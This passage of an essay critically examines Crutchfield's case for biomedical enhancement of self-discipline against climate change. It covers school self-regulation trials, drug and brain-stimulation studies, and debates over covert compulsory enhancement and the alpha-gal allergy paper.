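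Crutchfield also doubts that social reform can replace enhancement, because he thinks reform takes the self-discipline that people lack. He points to the COVID-19 pandemic, which required a great deal of discipline from everyone. But voting for a rule takes much less discipline than keeping a private resolution for decades. Someone who would never give up petrol on her own can vote to end the sale of petrol cars, and once the law takes effect she has less temptation to resist. The political obstacle is to find a majority and make everyone else comply, and more self-discipline would help with that only if the majority already wanted such a law.

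None of these experiments measured self-control, so they leave open whether motivated people with more of it cooperate for longer. Crutchfield cites no study that measures it either. He relies on familiar facts, such as the "cheat days" that diet advisers recommend and the number of attempts people often need to change a habit. These facts show that lapses are common, but not how much they damage a joint effort.

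### How many slips are too many?

Even if everyone were fully motivated, a group would find it very hard to keep a faultless record. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each person slips in public on one day in a thousand, and that one slip does not affect the chance of another. One person then has a 69% chance (0.999^365) of getting through a year without a slip, but the chance that 100 people all do so is practically zero.

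Suppose that a drug makes slips a hundred times rarer, so that each person slips on one day in 100,000. The 100 people now have a 69% chance of a year without a slip, but 10,000 people have almost no chance. Eight billion people would have the same 69% chance only if each person slipped about once in 22 billion years. No plausible drug would achieve that, so if a single public defection really can make the whole enterprise fail, enhancing people will not save it.

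Crutchfield would do better to say that a joint effort can survive some defections but not too many. This is also more realistic, because warming depends on total emissions, so some people can make up for others, as they could in Hauser and colleagues' game. If one person took 20 units, the pool still refilled as long as the other four took no more than 30 between them. But if the effort can survive some defections, ordinary self-discipline may be enough, especially with taxes, laws or social pressure to support it. The reply to Estlund also fails, because people no longer need to complete a faultless series that is beyond their power.

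Enhancement could still make the difference in intermediate cases, where a joint effort fails because too many willing people lapse too often. To show that climate change is such a case, Crutchfield would need to estimate how much defection would make the effort fail and how much of the present shortfall comes from lapses. Someone who keeps flying has lapsed only if they meant to give it up, and Crutchfield himself thinks that most people lack the necessary judgments and motives.

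## Could self-discipline be raised, and could this be done without consent?

Some people intend to change how they live but fail to keep it up. Crutchfield thinks only biomedical enhancement could help enough of them. He considers education and social reform as alternatives but rejects both.

### Teaching self-discipline

Crutchfield's case against using education to raise self-discipline rests partly on his own schooling. He went to public schools throughout, and nobody there ever tried to improve his self-discipline or told him that he could improve it. In his experience, pupils either have it or must acquire it on their own. He concludes that teaching is too far behind to catch up with the need. Even with a good curriculum, some pupils would fail and later defect, and he expects books, apps and "lifehacks" to do worse.

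Schools may be able to teach self-discipline, even though they have not done so. Schunk, Berger and colleagues (2022), in *Teaching Self-Regulation*, agree with Crutchfield that it is missing from the timetable. One of them is Ernst Fehr, whose experiments on cooperation Crutchfield cites. In their randomized trial in Germany, six- and seven-year-olds received inexpensive training in self-regulation as part of their ordinary lessons, and their impulse control improved. Technology Decisions' *How early self-regulation increases educational success* reports that after one year the children read better and were better at spotting careless mistakes. After three years they were considerably more likely to enter a Gymnasium, the selective type of German secondary school.

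Other trials had less striking results. In *Short and Long-Term Effects on Academic Performance of a School-Based Training* (2022), Tuero, Núñez and colleagues taught learning strategies to third and fourth graders in a study of 761 pupils. Marks rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation, but this is a modest gain, and marks measure schoolwork rather than self-control. In *Red Light, Purple Light! Results of an Intervention to Promote School Readiness*, preschool children in a programme scored higher on self-regulation than those who did not take part, but the difference was not statistically significant.

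So schools can probably teach some self-discipline, at least to young children, which weakens Crutchfield's case against education. But none of these researchers followed pupils into adulthood to see whether they kept promises to strangers that required sacrifice. Crutchfield is also right that education alone would be slow, since a child who starts school today will not run a household for many years.

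Crutchfield compares today's education with the drug he hopes for, but a drug would be slow too. Somebody would have to discover it, test it and distribute it to billions of people, and it would not work equally well for all of them.

### Who would cooperate in the enhancement?

The philosophers Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell would change social conditions instead. Fabiano (2020) sets out their case in *Technological moral enhancement or traditional moral progress?* Buchanan and Powell agree with Persson and Savulescu that evolution left people badly prepared for problems such as climate change, but deny that it left human morality rigid, because how a trait evolved does not determine how far culture can change it now. Their main example is the abolition of slavery, in which people came to care about outsiders despite a supposedly fixed preference for their own group. They think such concern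 spreads more easily where there is less violence, scarcity and disease. On this view, a government that prevents a pandemic also makes its citizens more likely to treat each other well.

Crutchfield's reply, that reform takes the self-discipline people lack, also counts against his own proposal. Governments or companies would have to pay for the research, regulators would have to approve the drug, and nearly everyone would have to take it. Each person would accept some risk of side effects for a benefit that goes mostly to other people, many of them not yet born, and some people already refuse vaccines that would protect them personally. Enhancement is therefore another joint effort, and conditional cooperators might wait for others to go first.

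Fabiano wants to pursue both enhancement and reform. He argues that reform may not be enough, citing the abolition of slavery, which was slow and met violent resistance. He suggests that if abolitionists had had a technology that helped defenders of slavery see slaves as their equals, it might have prevented the American Civil War. But they would have had to persuade those defenders to use it, and the ones most willing to agree would have needed it least.

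Crutchfield's best answer is that taking a drug once demands much less discipline than decades of restraint. Someone could go to the clinic on a day when they had enough self-discipline and keep the benefit afterward. This would work if one dose lasted for life. If people had to take a pill every morning, those with the least self-discipline would be the most likely to forget it. The answer also helps Buchanan and Powell, since voting for a law also requires discipline on only one day.

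### What would people take?

Crutchfield has no obvious substance to recommend, but he suggests starting with one that increases shame, because the economists Samuel Bowles and Herbert Gintis think shame helps to keep people contributing to a common goal. Campaigns against smoking have used it too. But he has doubts, because shame is unpleasant and a world full of ashamed people might be worse off than the future people they failed to protect.

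A further difficulty is that Crutchfield distinguishes self-discipline from motivation and emotion, and shame is an emotion that works by giving people a new motive. The academic who books a flight would feel worse about it and might stay at home, but she would be no better at keeping a resolution. She might also fly and tell nobody, which would avoid discouraging her colleagues but still burn the fuel.

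Recent drug trials have mostly involved patients. Semaglutide, a drug for diabetes and weight loss, has attracted attention because some people who take it lose interest in alcohol. *Once-Weekly Semaglutide in Adults With Alcohol Use Disorder* (2025) describes a randomized trial. According to a review, *Glucagon-like Peptide-1 Receptor Agonists and Alcohol Use Outcomes* (2026), patients on the drug had weaker cravings and drank less on the days they drank, but their drinks per calendar day did not differ significantly from the placebo group's. It is unclear how the drug works. *When weight-loss drugs reduce drinking* (2026) lists weight loss, aversion caused by the treatment, and changes in the brain's response to reward as possible explanations. Under each explanation, the drug may make alcohol less tempting without making anyone better at resisting temptation.

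The results for brain stimulation are mixed:

- In *Repeated prefrontal transcranial direct current stimulation improves behavioral regulation* (2026), 80 young adults who used their phones too much received either a weak electric current through the scalp or a sham treatment. After three sessions a week for 12 weeks, the treated group used their phones less than the other.
- *Comparative efficacy of non-invasive brain stimulation for attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder* (2025) pooled trials and found no statistically significant improvement in inhibitory control over sham treatment.
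- In *Right‑DLPFC rTMS Transiently Modulates Risky Decision‐Making and EEG Oscillatory Activity* (2026), magnetic pulses made healthy adults choose worse in a gambling task. Their performance returned to normal once the pulses stopped.

These studies offer some hope of weakening particular cravings and habits, but a treatment that would help healthy people keep up many sacrifices for decades is still a long way off. Attending 36 sessions to cut down on phone use also requires some self-discipline to begin with.

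### The argument for secrecy

Before he wrote the chapter, Crutchfield had considered people who would refuse enhancement. In *Compulsory Moral Bioenhancement Should Be Covert* (2019), he remarks that volunteers are not the people to worry about. He argues that if moral bioenhancement should be compulsory, it should also be covert. He assumes that the enhancement is safe, effective and necessary to prevent ultimate harm. He does not defend compulsion itself, and he points out that readers who cannot accept secrecy may use the same conditional to reject compulsion.

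Compulsory enhancement would protect whole populations, so Crutchfield classes it as a public health measure, like vaccination and quarantine. Public health ethics allows more limits on liberty than the ethics of treating a single patient. He then compares two programmes that give children the same enhancement, one that parents know about and doctors record, and another that only a few administrators know about.

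Crutchfield argues that a secret programme would serve utility better than an open one, because fewer people would escape it and nobody would suffer from knowing that the authorities had overridden their wishes. It would also restrict liberty less, since an open programme would have to tax, isolate or imprison people who refused. It would be more equal, because the rich could not opt out by paying a penalty and doctors who disapproved could not spare their own patients. It would also be fairer, because everyone would share the burden.

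Crutchfield concedes that an open programme is more transparent and may do more for solidarity and trust. If the public discovered a secret one, the government might fall. He offers no criteria for ranking these values, but he still prefers secrecy because utility, liberty, equality and fairness have been more central to moral and political philosophy. This is a weak reason, because how much philosophers have written about liberty does not settle whether a small gain in liberty justifies a huge loss of trust.

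### Zambrano's objections

Zambrano (2019), in *Covert moral bioenhancement, public health, and autonomy*, doubts that enhancement is a public health matter at all. As Crutchfield reports his view, a public health measure may restrict liberty to prevent harm only if it meets three conditions:

1. The harm is specific and identifiable.
2. The mechanism that would cause it is identifiable.
3. There is direct evidence that the threat is immediate or imminent, or would be without the measure.

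Preventing ultimate harm fails the test that quarantine and whooping cough vaccines pass, because nobody knows what form the catastrophe would take, how it would come about or when.

In *It's better to be ignorant of our moral enhancement*, Crutchfield grants that covert enhancement fails these conditions but rejects them as too strict. They would rule out tobacco taxes, since cancer may come decades later or never. They would also rule out quarantine for a new disease until scientists understood how it spreads. He adds that the conditions are vague, asking why lung cancer would count as an immediate threat if the next generation's displacement by global warming would not.

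His examples show that the conditions are too strict as a general rule. But a tobacco tax is mild, and quarantine usually ends after days or weeks. Authorities might reasonably need better evidence before they permanently alter people's minds. Crutchfield's 2019 paper itself requires benefits to be proportionate to the burdens. His 2023 proposal would do better on Zambrano's test, because scientists understand how emissions warm the planet and can identify many of the resulting harms.

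Zambrano also objects that secrecy undermines autonomy, because only people who know about the enhancement can examine their new desires and then embrace or reject them. Crutchfield answers that if people could simply reject the effects, the enhancement would not work. He also compares covert enhancement to ordinary framing effects. A grey square looks lighter against a dark border than against a pale one, even to a viewer who knows about the illusion. If such effects do not destroy autonomy, he argues, covert enhancement need not do so either.

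Crutchfield thinks secrecy even helps with authenticity, the part of autonomy that requires people to embrace their desires as their own. He thinks people do this more easily if they don't know that someone else gave them the desires. Zambrano imagines an evil genius who secretly gives people wicked desires, and says these are surely not authentic. Crutchfield accepts that they would be authentic, because every desire has outside causes. For example, a display of watermelons at the front of a shop makes customers want watermelon.

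The comparison leaves out an important difference. Customers can see the watermelons, walk past them and learn how shops arrange their goods, but a victim of the evil genius can't see the interference, avoid it or learn how it works.

### How much safer would secrecy make anyone?

In *Should Moral Bioenhancement Be Covert?*, Austin-Eames (2023) accepts for the sake of argument that public health values should decide whether enhancement is covert, and agrees that an open programme would leave more people unenhanced. But Crutchfield never estimates how much this would raise the risk of ultimate harm. If the increase is tiny, it cannot justify deceiving billions of people.

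Austin-Eames imagines a government that disguises COVID-19 vaccines as flu vaccines to reach everyone. Only 3% of people in the UK refused the vaccine in the summer of 2021, so the deception would have gained little and could have done enormous damage if the public had found out. A secret enhancement programme would involve many people and organisations, and one of them would probably reveal it. The public might then distrust ordinary vaccination programmes too, and there could be riots.

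Crutchfield suggests that enhanced administrators might be more strongly motivated to keep the secret. They might equally feel a stronger duty to reveal it.

Austin-Eames also questions whether secrecy would leave people freer, since those who do not know about an interference only believe they are freer than they are. An open programme would at least let them refuse and accept the penalty, a choice they would not have under a secret one. Crutchfield could reply that refusal increases the danger to everyone, but he would again need to say by how much. Austin-Eames does not conclude that an open programme is better overall, and calls for research on how many people would refuse, how dangerous they would be and how the public would feel about compulsory enhancement, which many might welcome.

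In the 2023 chapter, Crutchfield relies on this earlier work to say that compulsory or secret enhancement need not sacrifice liberty, autonomy, equality or utility. But the argument for secrecy does not apply well to self-discipline. Secrecy is meant to reach people who have no interest in becoming better, and self-discipline only helps people do what they already want to do. If a drug secretly increased the self-discipline of someone who did not care about future generations, she would pursue her own aims more steadily, and these might include campaigning against climate laws. People who do care have a reason to volunteer, because the drug could help them.

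A few refusals would also matter less. One unenhanced person with a deadly virus might kill millions, but if 3% of people refused a drug meant to cut emissions, the other 97% could still make most of the cuts.

### A meat allergy as moral enhancement

In "Beneficial Bloodsucking" (2025), Crutchfield and his colleague Blake Hereth discuss alpha-gal syndrome, an allergy to red meat and other products from mammals that people can develop after a tick bite. The syndrome is a biological influence that already changes what people eat, and they call it a moral bioenhancer if and when it motivates people to stop eating meat. They argue that if eating meat is wrong, so are efforts to prevent the spread of the syndrome.

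The College Fix's *professors paper about spreading tick borne meat allergy in humans prompts backlash* quotes Crutchfield and Hereth's main argument. They argue that an act is strongly obligatory, unless weightier reasons count against it, if it prevents the world from becoming significantly worse, violates nobody's rights and promotes virtuous action or character. They claim that promoting the allergy meets all three conditions. They also write that the allergy has "no significant negative effects on human health" as long as people avoid meat.

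The medical evidence contradicts this. Kersh and Salzer (2026), in *A Report on the Public Health Response to Alpha-Gal Syndrome*, describe the allergy as life-threatening. Some patients have only mild symptoms and can eat dairy products or even a little meat, but others react to fumes from cooking meat, and some reactions have been fatal. Patients who give up meat are still at risk, because medicines, cosmetics and many other foods contain ingredients from mammals, and accidental exposure is common. About 30% of patients with the syndrome at Vanderbilt University Medical Center report symptoms of anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction.

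Ebert and Koeder (2026), in *Why It Is Wrong to Promote Alpha-Gal Syndrome*, reject all three parts of the argument. They argue that most people who avoid red meat eat more poultry and fish, so more animals would suffer and die. They also argue that deliberately causing the allergy would violate people's right against interference with their bodies. They reject the comparison with vaccination because vaccination benefits the recipient's health, while the allergy brings only lifelong risks. Finally, they argue that someone who avoids beef for fear of an allergic reaction acts from self-interest rather than virtue. Ebert and Koeder would instead rely on education, persuasion and structural reform.

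Their point about rights is the strongest because it holds whatever people eat instead. The point about poultry is less relevant to Crutchfield's concern with the climate, since producing chicken causes much lower emissions than producing beef.

When The College Fix asked Crutchfield whether the paper advocates spreading the illness, he said no, described it as a hypothetical framework for discussion, and added that he is not even a vegetarian. His medical school called it a thought experiment, and Symonds, in *Controversy over WMed professors' paper on spreading tickborne disease* (2026), reports that the fact-checking site Snopes agreed. Koeder (2026), in *Published today*, reads it as a theoretical scenario meant to highlight cruelty in the meat industry. This answers the accusation that the two men were planning to make people ill, but their claim about health is still a factual mistake.

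Even a harmless version of the allergy would not strengthen self-discipline. It would give people a new reason to avoid one kind of food, but it would not make them better at giving up flights or switching off lights. They might need more self-discipline than before, because they would have to check the ingredients of everything they ate.

The allergy replaces self-discipline with a penalty. This may not matter to future generations, since lower emissions help them whether people act from virtue or fear. But Crutchfield rejects state punishment as too invasive, and the allergy is a punishment inside people's own bodies that they cannot appeal. If a penalty is acceptable, a tax on beef is better, because it makes nobody ill and voters can repeal it.
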